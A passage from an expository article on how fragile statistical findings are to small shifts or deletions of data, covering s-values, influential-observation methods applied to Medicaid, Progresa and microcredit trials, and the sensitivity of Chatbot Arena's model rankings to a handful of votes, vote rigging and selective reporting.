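where D is the smallest KL divergence, in nats, of any reweighting that brings the estimate to zero. If a tiny shift is enough, s is close to 1 and the finding is fragile. If no reweighting can do it, D is infinite and s is 0. The s-value runs the same way as a p-value, in that low numbers are reassuring, but a p-value concerns sampling noise and the s-value concerns a change of population.

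When the estimate is the mean of some quantity Z, Gupta and Rothenhäusler compute the s-value with a search over one number:

s = smallest value over λ of E[exp(λZ)]

The weights that achieve it are an exponential tilt, with Z in place of the loss. If Z has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is

s = exp(−μ²/(2σ²))

This formula does not include the sample size, so a mean of half a standard deviation has an s-value of 0.88 whether the sample has a hundred people or a million.

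Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they say the threshold should depend on the shifts one expects. For normal data, an s-value of 0.6 corresponds to a mean of about one standard deviation. That is a very demanding standard for a social programme, and all the estimates below fall far short of it.

#### Shifts in one variable

The unrestricted adversary can pick out individuals by their outcomes, so Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define s-values for shifts in a single variable, such as age. The adversary can then change how common each age is, but not the distribution of other variables among people of the same age. The formula for s uses the average of Z at each age in place of Z. Hu and colleagues restrict their adversary in a similar way, allowing it to reweight only categories.

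Suppose a training course raises weekly earnings by $3 for older workers and lowers them by $1 for younger ones, with equal numbers of each. The average effect is $1. It falls to zero if the share of older workers drops from 50% to 25%, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.131 nats, so the s-value for age is 0.88. If the course instead raised younger workers' earnings by $1, no mixture of ages could bring the average to zero, and the s-value would be 0.

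A regression slope is harder to handle than a mean because the search can stop at a local optimum. Gupta and Rothenhäusler offer a simpler estimate that is never above the true s-value. A high estimate therefore proves that a slope is unstable, but an unstable slope can also have a low estimate.

Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets from 1973 with almost the same fitted line and p-value, illustrates how the s-value of a regression slope can vary. In the first dataset, the points scatter around a straight line. The slope's s-value is 0.465 overall but 0 for shifts in the horizontal variable alone, since a straight line has the same slope wherever one samples it. In the second, the points follow a curve, and both s-values are 0.63. In the fourth, ten of the eleven points share the same horizontal position, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. The slope's s-value is still 0, so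 a low s-value evidently does not mean that many observations support a finding. Reweighting cannot reverse the slope because the eleventh point is higher than all the others, and deleting that point leaves the slope undefined.

One economic example is the National Supported Work programme, a job-training experiment of the 1970s with 722 participants. Training raised earnings in 1978 by an estimated $820, with a standard error of $492. A shift in any one of five variables (age, education, earnings in 1975, being Black or being Hispanic) could reverse the sign of this estimate, which was particularly sensitive to the first three.

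A split of the same participants suggests that such reversals happen. Other researchers had earlier selected a subset of 445 people whose 1974 earnings were known and who differed from the rest in several characteristics. The estimated effect was $1,637 in the subset and −$848 among everyone else, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors, which is probably more than noise. Gupta and Rothenhäusler then trained on the second group plus a few people from the subset, and reweighted them to match the average age, education and 1975 earnings of the rest of the subset. The reweighted estimate was closer to the effect in the rest of the subset than the unweighted one.

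### Deleting observations

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how few observations one would have to delete to overturn a study's conclusion. Most readers will find that number easier to interpret than a divergence of 0.1 nats. The paper defines the Maximum Influence Perturbation as the largest change in a result that can be produced by deleting at most a share α of the data. The Most Influential Set is the set of observations whose deletion produces that change.

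The result may be an estimate or one end of its confidence interval, so the same definition covers three ways to overturn a positive, significant finding: making it negative, insignificant, or significantly negative.

Broderick and colleagues give two practical reasons to care whether removing a few observations changes a finding. Survey teams fail to find some households, others refuse to answer, and some answers get lost in processing. Researchers can't safely assume that these losses are random. A policy will also apply to people who differ somewhat from those in the study.

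Deletion is a reweighting, so it has a price in nats. After a share α has gone, each remaining observation has weight 1/(1 − α), and the divergence is

(1 − α) × (1/(1 − α)) × log(1/(1 − α)) = −log(1 − α)

When one deletes a small share α of the data, the divergence D is nearly α, so deleting 1% gives a divergence of 0.01005 nats. Since exp(−D) is 1 − α, any finding that changes sign when one deletes 1% of the data has an s-value of at least 0.99. The s-value may be higher, because other ways of reweighting the data can often shift a result by the same amount with a smaller divergence.

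#### Influence instead of exhaustive search

Finding the Most Influential Set by testing every combination is impractical. There are 1.05 billion ways to delete four observations from 400, so trying them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years.

Broderick and colleagues replace the search with a calculation based on influence, the rate at which a result changes as one observation's weight moves away from 1. For a mean, an observation's influence is its distance from the mean divided by n. For the slope of a line fitted by ordinary least squares (OLS), which minimises the sum of squared errors, it is

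(x − average x) × (vertical distance from the line) / (sum over all points of (x − average x)²)

An observation therefore needs both an unusual x and a poor fit to have much influence on the slope. The method is as follows:

1. run the original analysis once and compute every observation's influence,
2. sort the observations by influence,
3. delete those that push hardest towards the original conclusion, up to a share α, and add up their influences to predict the change, and
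4. run the analysis again without them.

The predicted change is called the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. It is defined for any estimator that solves a set of smooth equations, including most of the regressions that economists use. Software can automatically compute the derivatives it requires.

If refitting the model without the selected observations changes the sign of the estimate, then removing a set of that size can reverse the finding, however crude the method that selected it. If the sign does not change, a better search might still find a set of the same size that reverses it.

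### A t-statistic of 20

A very precise estimate can be fragile. In an artificial example, a million normally distributed outcomes have a mean of 0.02 standard deviations. The standard error of the mean is 0.001 standard deviations, so the t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 20, well above the 2 that would satisfy most economists.

Removing the highest 0.7% of outcomes, the roughly 7,150 observations more than about 2.45 standard deviations above the mean, lowers the mean to zero. The KL divergence of the remaining sample from the full sample is about 0.0072 nats.

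A smooth tilt changes the distribution much less than deletion does. The formula for normal data gives a divergence of 0.02²/2 = 0.0002 nats, about a thirty-sixth of that for deletion, and an s-value of 0.9998. An outcome three standard deviations above the mean gets a weight of 0.94 and one three below gets 1.06, a difference between two populations that few people would notice.

The standard error misses this sensitivity because it measures only how much the estimate would vary across samples from the same population. With the million observations, the 95% confidence interval allows for shifts of about 0.000002 nats, a hundredth of what it takes to erase the effect. With a hundred million observations, the t-statistic would be 200, but deleting the top 0.7% would still erase the effect, as would a tilt of 0.0002 nats. More data narrows the confidence interval but does not make the effect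 larger relative to the spread of outcomes.

Broderick and colleagues put this in general terms. Their "noise" is the standard error multiplied by √n, which settles at a constant as the sample grows. The largest predicted change from deleting a share α is

noise × shape

where the shape depends on α and on how the influences are distributed. At α = 1%, the shape is 0.0266 for normally distributed influences and can never exceed 0.0995. The half-width of a 95% confidence interval is the noise times 1.96/√n, which shrinks. With normal influences, the two are equal at about 5,400 observations, and in larger samples deleting 1% can move an estimate further than the confidence interval allows.

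A significant result may survive the deletion of observations if the effect is large relative to the noise. But Broderick and colleagues show that deleting any fixed share of the observations makes an insignificant estimate significant once the sample is large enough.

### Medicaid, cash transfers and small loans

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known randomised trials. The table shows how many observations they deleted for each kind of change, with the share of the sample in brackets. An asterisk marks a refitted estimate that had the opposite sign but was not statistically significant.

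| Result | Estimate (standard error) | Change of sign | Change in whether significant | Significant with opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid: health good or better | 0.133 (0.026) | 275 (1.18%) | 162 (0.69%) | 381 (1.63%)* |
| Medicaid: days of unimpaired activity | 1.32 (0.56) | 73 (0.33%) | 10 (0.05%) | 144 (0.66%)* |
| Progresa: poor households | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.63%) | 435 (4.14%) | 986 (9.37%) |
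| Progresa: other households | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) | 3 (0.07%) | 92 (2.16%)* |
| Microcredit: profits in Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 14 (0.08%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Microcredit: profits in the Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 (0.81%) | 4 (0.36%) | 58 (5.21%) |

#### Oregon's Medicaid lottery

In 2008 about 90,000 people entered a lottery in Oregon for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Finkelstein and co-authors compared winners and losers a year later and reported in 2012 that coverage improved all seven of their health measures, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. Broderick and colleagues reproduced these results using survey responses from 23,741 people.

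For six of the seven measures, deleting less than 1% of the sample reversed the sign of the estimate. The seventh, whether people rated their health as good or better, required deleting 1.18%. Removing statistical significance took fewer deletions, and deleting ten people was enough for the number of days on which poor health did not limit normal activities.

The artificial example makes these numbers less surprising. With 23,000 people and normally distributed influences, an estimate needs a t-statistic of about 4 to keep its sign when someone deletes the worst 1%. Four of the seven estimates had t-statistics below that threshold. Two others changed sign despite larger t-statistics, because influences in real data are not normally distributed.

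#### Progresa

Progresa was a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages. Angelucci and De Giorgi (2009) found that household consumption rose among recipients and among neighbours not poor enough to qualify.

The effect on recipients is among the most robust that Broderick and colleagues found. In the last period studied, they had to delete 4.1% of the sample to make the effect insignificant, 6.6% to change its sign and 9.4% to make it significantly negative. The corresponding figures for the period before were 1.5%, 3.6% and 6.1%. Measured in nats, even the most robust of these results is fragile, since its t-statistic of 7.6 in a sample of about 10,500 gives an s-value of roughly 0.997.

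The effect on the neighbours was much weaker. In each of the last two periods, deleting three households made it insignificant, though its t-statistic was only 2.3 to begin with. More troubling, deleting only 21 households in one period and 30 in the other reversed its sign.

Angelucci and De Giorgi had already discarded households with consumption above 10,000, all of them neighbours rather than recipients. Broderick and colleagues take this as evidence that trimming outliers does not make a result robust. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, disagree about why the result is fragile. They found that many of the households the method deletes had consumption 5 or 10 standard deviations above the mean, and some more than 20, so the trimming had evidently left a long tail.

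Azar and colleagues refitted the data with the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones, limiting how far any single household's consumption can move the estimate. Reversing the sign then took two to six times as many deletions, and the estimates stayed close to the original ones. They read this as support for the 2009 findings. The Huber loss somewhat changes what is being estimated, because it gives less weight to households with very large gains, which a government might want to count in full. The choice of loss seems to matter little here, since the two estimates nearly agree.

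Azar and colleagues also prove that OLS is stable if the share of observations deleted shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, provided the observations are independent, extreme values are rare and no combination of variables is nearly constant. OLS is not stable if that share stays fixed. The artificial example is consistent with this, since 0.7% is a fixed share, and deleting only about 270 of its million observations moves the mean by just one standard error. If a handful of deletions reverses the finding of a large study, the data probably break one of these conditions, and they recommend finding out which. In a study of economic growth and satellite images of night-time lights, for example, the influential observations came from only a few countries and years, so they were far from independent.

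#### Microcredit

Seven randomised trials in different countries tested whether access to small loans raises the profits of household businesses. The largest, in Mexico, covered 16,561 households and estimated that access lowered profits by $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of $5.88.

Removing one household and refitting changed the estimate from −4.55 to 0.40, the same value its influence had implied. The standard error also fell from 5.88 to 3.19, so this household accounted for about 70% of the estimate's variance. If the two arms of the trial were about the same size, the household's profit differed from the average in its arm by about $41,000 in a fortnight. With 15 households removed, the estimate was a significant gain of $7.03.

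Removing one household also changes the sign of the estimate in Ethiopia. However, none of the seven original estimates was significant, so there was little reason to rely on their signs. The Mexican trial's result, for example, was already consistent with either a gain or a loss. The significant gain after 15 deletions is harder to dismiss, because the original confidence interval ran only from about −16 to 7.

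Broderick and colleagues tried two ways to avoid the problem of extreme profits. They first repeated the analysis for spending on temptation goods such as alcohol and cigarettes, which varies much less. In India, microcredit had significantly reduced this spending, but deleting 41 households, or 0.6%, reversed the sign of the estimated effect. They then fitted a Bayesian model designed for data with extreme values to all seven trials. Deleting 0.21% of the households reversed the model's estimate of the average effect on positive profits.

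The pattern also appears in biology. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, compared gene activity in healthy and diseased gut cells. Deleting fewer than 1% of the cells changed the result for thousands of genes, and deleting a single cell was enough for hundreds of them.

### A worst case is not a likely case

In the artificial example, deleting the top 0.7% of outcomes moves the mean by 0.02 standard deviations. Deleting a random 0.7% would typically move it by about 0.00008 standard deviations, some 240 times less. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, point out that any statistical finding breaks down under arbitrary distribution shifts, and that very small shifts are usually enough. A test that almost every study fails would not help readers decide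 which studies to trust.

In a randomised trial, a change of population affects the treated and untreated groups alike, because chance decided who went into which. To overturn a positive effect in the Oregon Medicaid study, however, the adversary deletes lottery winners in good health and losers in poor health. No change in who lives in Oregon would produce this pattern, but it could arise if illness affected the survey responses of winners and losers differently. For a trial, the method therefore seems more informative about missing data than about new populations.

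The worst case is fairly plausible for the Mexican household. If the survey team had failed to interview a random tenth of the households, it would have had a one in ten chance of missing that one.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann describe two ways to study distribution shifts without assuming such a strong adversary. One is to compute s-values for single variables and compare them with shifts that have occurred. They cite work that measured the KL divergence between the populations of different national surveys, one variable at a time. If a result would change only under a larger shift in the age distribution than any two surveys show, it is probably safe from changes in age.

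The other treats the shift as random. Each event has a slightly different probability in the sampled population than in the target population, and the differences have no particular direction. This doesn't change the estimate but multiplies its variance by a factor δ². Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann estimate δ² from how far several valid estimates of the same effect disagree, or from the gap between a sample average, such as average age, and its known value in the target population. If δ is 5, the standard error in the artificial example rises from 0.001 to 0.005, and the effect of 0.02 is still four standard errors from zero. If an adversary can shift the distribution by up to 0.0002 nats, the confidence interval must extend a further 0.02 in each direction, so it includes zero however large the sample is.

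Which of these is appropriate depends on whether anything could push the shift in the harmful direction. For example, a survey that loses its most successful borrowers because they have moved away is not losing people at random. Broderick and colleagues suggest reading results that fail their test as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations, but do not advise discarding them.

### Influential sets that the approximation misses

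The method can also wrongly report that a result is stable. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, built three datasets in which deleting at most 1% of the points reverses the slope of an OLS line. The influence method failed on all three.

The first has 1,000 points along a line with a slope of −1, and one point a million units away in both directions. That point pulls the fitted line so close to itself that the slope becomes nearly +1 and the point's own error is almost zero. Because influence is proportional to the error, the method deletes one of the ordinary points instead, and the slope does not change sign. In the Mexican trial, the extreme household could not bring its own error close to zero, because the estimate was a difference between two averages over thousands of households.

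In the second dataset, ten points form a distant cluster, and deleting the cluster changes the overall slope from 0.52 to −0.99. Deleting any one of the ten changes the slope little because the other nine keep the fitted line close to where it was. Each cluster point therefore has only a modest influence, and the method selects a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones. Statisticians call this masking. Computing the exact effect of deleting each point on its own doesn't solve the problem, because the error comes from adding up the separate effects.

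The third dataset has 1,000 points with almost no variation in x and ten points some distance away. Those ten points supply nearly all the information about the slope, and deleting them changes the slope from 7.40 to about −1.04.

A greedy search found the right points in every case. It calculates exactly how much the slope would change without each point, which for OLS needs no extra refits. It then deletes the point whose removal moves the slope furthest towards a reversal, refits the line and repeats. Once it has deleted part of a cluster, the effect of removing the remaining points becomes easier to detect. The exact effects matter in the first dataset, where a greedy search based on influence makes the same mistake as the original method. The search needs one refit per deletion, so deleting 0.1% of the Mexican households takes 16 refits. The search with exact effects succeeded in every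 test that Huang and colleagues ran on real and artificial data, except on datasets they constructed to defeat it. These results don't guarantee that it will succeed on other real datasets.

The approximation can also fail outside OLS. In the Bayesian model of microcredit, one parameter measured how much the effect varied between countries. Broderick and colleagues deleted the 0.5% of households whose removal was predicted to lower this parameter most, but it rose when they refitted the model. The parameter cannot fall below zero, and a linear prediction ignores this limit.

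### Exact searches and certificates

A greedy search can fail to find a small set of observations whose removal changes a result, even when one exists. Removing the 697 households in the Progresa result, for instance, is enough to reverse the effect on recipients, but removing a smaller set might do so too. Ruling this out requires a lower bound on the size of any such set.

Moitra and Rohatgi devised an algorithm for OLS that uses the equations that determine the fitted coefficients. For every variable in the regression, the weighted average of that variable times the error must be zero. If the coefficient of interest is set to zero and the others are also fixed in advance, these equations are linear in the weights. Finding the weights between 0 and 1 that satisfy them with the least total deletion is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Deleting whole points is a special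 case of reducing their weights, so the smallest total over all possible values of the other coefficients can't exceed the number of whole points that would have to be deleted.

The problem is hard because the other coefficients could take any values. Moitra and Rohatgi try a finite grid of values, and the number of linear programs grows like P^(P/2) for P coefficients. Ignoring constant factors, that is 16 for four coefficients, 100,000 for ten and about ten trillion for twenty. The Medicaid regressions have too many control variables for this method to be feasible.

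Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, used commercial optimisation software to search for small sets of observations whose removal changes a regression result. The software divides the possible solutions into regions and discards a region once it can prove that nothing better lies inside. They report that this approach and exact greedy methods for special cases largely outperformed earlier techniques in regressions with a few dimensions. Proving that no small set exists was still slow in three or more dimensions, though they made some progress with a spectral algorithm. In Huang and colleagues' three examples, the software found the influential set when it started from a solution with fractional weights, but missed it when it had to delete whole points from the start.

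Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, developed an efficient algorithm that produces certificates, which are proofs that a regression result cannot be overturned by removing fewer than a certain number of observations. They ran it on well-known economic datasets with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of observations, and they describe the results as the first useful certificates for four or more dimensions. A certificate gives a lower bound on the number of deletions needed to overturn a result, and an analyst can get an upper bound by finding a set of deletions that overturns it when the regression is refitted. These certificates apply to OLS, so they do not cover the Medicaid estimates that use the lottery as an instrument for coverage, or the Bayesian model of microcredit.

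## Chatbot rankings that turn on a handful of votes

The removal test that Broderick and colleagues applied to economic findings also works on rankings. On the website Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site turns these votes into a public ranking that AI developers use to judge their models. Here the test is to find the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model in first place.

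### From votes to scores

Win rates alone would make a poor ranking, because a model can win more often just by facing weaker opponents. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, the site instead uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use in preference training, but it scores whole models rather than single responses. With a score θᵢ for each model i, the formula is

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

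The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression with one coefficient per model. Only differences between scores matter, so the site fixes the score of one reference model.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes. The best fit gives A a 60% chance of winning, so the gap between their scores is log(60/40) = 0.405. Arena displays scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so A leads by 70 points. If B also beats a third model, C, at odds of two to one, the formula multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C at three to one, even if no votes have compared the two. The formula cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

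The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so Chatbot Arena counted each decisive vote as two wins for the winning model and each tie as one win for each side. If A and B also tie 20 times, A has 140 wins to B's 100 and its lead shrinks to 58 points. Leaving ties out, as Arena does in an alternative ranking, would restore the 70-point lead.

A single vote moves a model's score more when the result is more unexpected. The effect is proportional to the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of a win. For a model with a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers the score nine times as much as a win raises it.

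### Searching for votes that change the top

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, test whether removing a small share of the votes can change which models are in the top k. This can happen only if a model in the top k falls below one outside it, so only pairs with one model from each group need to be checked. For the top five of 60 models, there are 275 such pairs. For each pair, the method applies the influence-based removal test from the previous section to the gap between the two scores. It removes the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead, up to a chosen share of the data, then refits the scores to see whether the two models change places.

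The removed votes may involve any models, not just the pair being compared. The method starts with the closest pair and stops at the first pair whose order reverses. Checking the top-one and top-five rankings on about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

As with the economic findings, refitting confirms any reversal the method reports, but the method can miss a reversal that exists, because the influence approximation can overlook votes that matter only as a group. The researchers did not try a greedy search for such groups, so their counts are upper limits on the smallest number of votes needed to reverse a ranking.

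### Nine rankings

The researchers tested public datasets from Chatbot Arena and three related sites, where people compare models that interpret images (Vision Arena), build web pages (Webdev Arena) or search the web (Search Arena). They also tested MT-bench, which compares six models on 80 fixed questions. For Chatbot Arena and MT-bench, they included datasets judged by a language model. They used basketball and tennis results for comparison. The last column of the table shows how many votes were removed to change which models tied for first place when ranks come from confidence intervals.

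| Dataset | Judge | Removed to change first place | Share | Removed to change the tied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% | – |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 25 |
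| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% | 40 |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% | – |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% | 92 |

Removing two of Chatbot Arena's 57,477 votes is a reweighting with a KL divergence of 0.000035 nats. Changing the top three required removing 29 votes, but removing three was enough to change the top five, and removing one was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty.

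The top two models in this dataset were preview versions of GPT-4 from November 2023 and January 2024, so the result is not evidence of which model leads today. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked the two versions 284th and 283rd out of 427 models.

In both removed votes, the same GPT-4 version lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to make Python code installable, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. The paper contradicts itself about which GPT-4 version originally ranked first. But removing a model's losses raises its score, so the version that lost these votes must have started in second place.

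When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it picked GPT-4's answer each time as the one a typical user would prefer. That makes the votes unusual, but the users may have had reasons that GPT-5.1 did not account for. The Bradley–Terry formula does not use the prompts, so removing two other losses to the same opponents would have had the same effect.

The sports results show that the problem also occurs outside chatbot rankings. The basketball data cover the 50 teams with the most games in NBA history, and the best of them have very similar records. The type of judge does not explain the fragility either. On Chatbot Arena, changing the top three required removing fewer votes when a language model was the judge, while changing first place, the top five or the top twenty required removing fewer when people were. Changing the top ten took one removal with either type of judge.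 On MT-bench, the ranking based on the language model's votes was more fragile at every cut-off.

### Does a near tie matter?

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how close the two GPT-4 versions were. In each of 100 trials, they removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, and first place changed in 23 of them. Removing a random 1% typically moves an estimate by about a tenth of its standard error, so a 23% reversal rate implies that the lead was about 7% of its standard error. Removing 0.1% changed first place in three of 100 trials, which implies a lead of about 6% of its standard error. A conventional significance test would require a lead of roughly two standard errors.

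In the Medicaid and Progresa studies, removing a few observations overturned statistically significant findings. Here, by contrast, the two votes decided an order that the data had never established, and later votes have not established it either. In an undated table from Arena, the two entries that match these models by developer, price and position have the same score, 1313 ± 4, after more than 90,000 votes each.

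Someone choosing between the two models therefore loses little by picking the worse one. The order matters more if a company advertises first place, or if a buyer considers only the top-ranked model.

Some results are fragile even without so close a tie. When the researchers deleted all votes involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 more votes to displace the leader. When they deleted all votes involving the second to fifth models, they had to remove 63, still only about 0.1% of the original dataset. In the other eight datasets, randomly removing 1% of the data never changed first place in 100 trials. But this is a weak test, because a lead of only 0.3 standard errors would usually pass it.

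#### Ranks from confidence intervals

Chatbot Arena also published ranks that allowed for sampling noise. It used the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the recorded votes and fits the scores to each. The range that contained 95% of a model's fitted scores was its confidence interval. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place.

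As the last column of the table shows, removing less than 1% of the votes was also enough to change the group in first place in these rankings in four of the seven datasets. The change was usually less serious than a new leader. In Chatbot Arena with human judges, Vision Arena and Search Arena, another model joined the leading group. In Webdev Arena, a sole leader came to share first place. When a model's interval falls just short of the leader's, a small change in the scores can make the two overlap, which probably explains why changing this ranking in Search Arena took fewer removals than changing the order of the scores.

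Using intervals shows the uncertainty in close results, but the ranking still has a sharp boundary between tied and not tied. The intervals also assume that votes are independent draws from one population, but Huang and colleagues point out that the same or similar people may cast many of the votes.

### Why MT-bench was more stable

Replacing GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top of MT-bench required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from Arena. MT-bench's designers wrote its 80 questions to separate models by skills such as mathematics and reasoning, whereas Arena's users can ask for anything, including poems and film recommendations. MT-bench's judges were also 58 experts, mostly graduate students, rather than anonymous visitors.

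Both explanations are plausible, but the study does not separate them from the choice of models. MT-bench has only six models, so there are fewer close rivals for first place, and the experiment with deleted rivals shows how much that matters. Sample size also contributes. If a lead is equally significant in two datasets, the share of votes that must be removed to overturn it is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so MT-bench's smaller sample would make the share about four times as large as in Chatbot Arena. The actual share is nearly 800 times as large, so most of the difference must come from a clearer lead, whether the questions, the judges or the models produced it.

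The researchers recommend that ranking sites ask voters how confident they are, filter out prompts that do not distinguish between models, and check the quality of votes. Better prompts and votes could widen the gaps between models that differ in quality, but they would not separate two equally good models.

### Votes cast to move the ranking

The votes in the removal test may all be honest, but some people may vote just to promote a model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that adding a few hundred such votes to about 1.7 million real ones could significantly change the top of the ranking. These votes contaminate the data because they do not come from the population that the ranking is supposed to represent.

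A second team, led by Yangsibo Huang, studied such manipulation and proposed three defences. Authentication makes it harder for one person to vote under many names, rate limits cap how many votes each account can cast, and statistical checks flag accounts whose votes are unlike those of ordinary users. All three make attacks more difficult but do not rule them out.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards any vote strongly at odds with the two models' past results. It reduced the effect, but the promoted model still rose by more than six places. Such a filter can also distort the results of honest voting. If one model beats another 80% of the time, a filter that rejects results with less than a 30% chance would discard all of its losses, making its lead look larger than it is. The two votes that decided first place in Chatbot Arena were upsets of this kind.

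Careless votes can have a similar effect. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and co-authors in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. That is a far larger share of the data than the removal experiments dropped, but the random votes were not chosen to favor any model.

### Choosing which result to publish

A developer can also influence a ranking without altering any votes, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies do this, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. One company had tested 27 private variants. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the published votes are an unbiased sample of a model's results, and choosing the best of several samples violates that assumption.

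In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. Noise alone would not normally produce so large a gain. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of a score is around 10 points, so the best of ten identical models would score about 15 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, so the variants would have to differ considerably in how much voters like them. The team also entered private variants on the real site and reports gains even from identical or nearly identical models.

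New votes correct only one of the two effects. If a variant came first by luck, its score will fall as more people vote. If voters really prefer it, the score will hold, but the developer has still had more chances than its competitors to find out what voters like.

The platform, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the paper contained several factual errors, including a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, which LMArena put at 40.9%. It also said that its policy prevents companies from reporting their highest test score, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, since a company can test dozens of models and release whichever scores highest.

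Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Researchers at Cohere helped write the paper, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, and Cohere's models appear in the ranking. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets any developer test several unreleased variants anonymously and withdraw them. But once the site starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or keep the score private. If a model collected its votes before release, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses lucky scores, but developers still benefit from having tried many variants.

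### How Arena ranks models now

Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with extra terms that adjust for the style of an answer. It no longer shows every pair of models equally often, because new and leading models get more comparisons. This may make the rankings less accurate. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes tests in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only if comparisons were spread evenly across models. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when they were not. Arena reweights the votes so that its sampling policy does not bias the scores. Its code, made public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, also calculates confidence intervals with a formula instead of the bootstrap.

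The site has also tightened its checks on votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a filter introduced in September 2025 removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Since January 2026, the site has more consistently removed votes where an answer revealed the model's identity. In May 2026, it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, so Arena added regression terms to correct for both biases.

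Since November 2025, Arena has reported a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's place when models are ordered by score. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow. The best place is still one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst place is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of the model's own.

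In Arena's undated table, the top three models have scores of 1526 ± 10, 1522 ± 5 and 1511 ± 6. The leader's interval starts at 1516, and the intervals of the next two models reach 1527 and 1517, so the leader's rank spread is 1 to 3. By 22 November 2026, when the site had 9,241,799 votes, the leader was Gemini 4 Carbon with 1527 points, seven more than the next model. A seven-point lead means winning about 51% of decisive votes.

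A new model's score depends mostly on its own comparisons, so its hold on first place can be insecure even when the leaderboard has millions of votes. The leader in the undated table had only 4,273 comparisons. Removing one of its wins against an equally strong opponent would lower its score by about 0.08 points, so removing about 50 such wins would erase its four-point lead over the second-place model. The rank spread already shows that the two models might be in the opposite order.

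## A test sample supplied by the party under test

So far, the adversary has been a way to calculate a worst case. In an audit, someone with a stake in the result may actually choose the sample. For example, a developer may report a metric on records it selected, and an auditor must decide whether to rely on that metric.

Suppose the developer of a diagnostic model holds 10,000 patient records, selects 1,500 of them and reports an error rate of 15%. Selection is a form of reweighting, in which each chosen record gets a weight of 6.67 and every other record gets 0. The calculation that warns a careful analyst about a shift therefore also limits what a self-interested selection could achieve. At worst, the model errs on every record that the developer left out, and its error rate on all 10,000 is

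0.15 × 15% + 0.85 × 100% = 87%

With 9,000 records in the sample, the same calculation would give 23.5%. The bound is useful only when the developer discloses almost everything.

To get a tighter bound, an auditor needs evidence that the sample resembles the full data. The smallest shift that lowers an error rate from 20% to 15% has a KL divergence of 0.0084 nats. If the auditor could show that the sample's divergence from the full data is smaller than this, a reported error rate of 15% would rule out a true rate of 20% or more.

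### Comparing the sample with the full data

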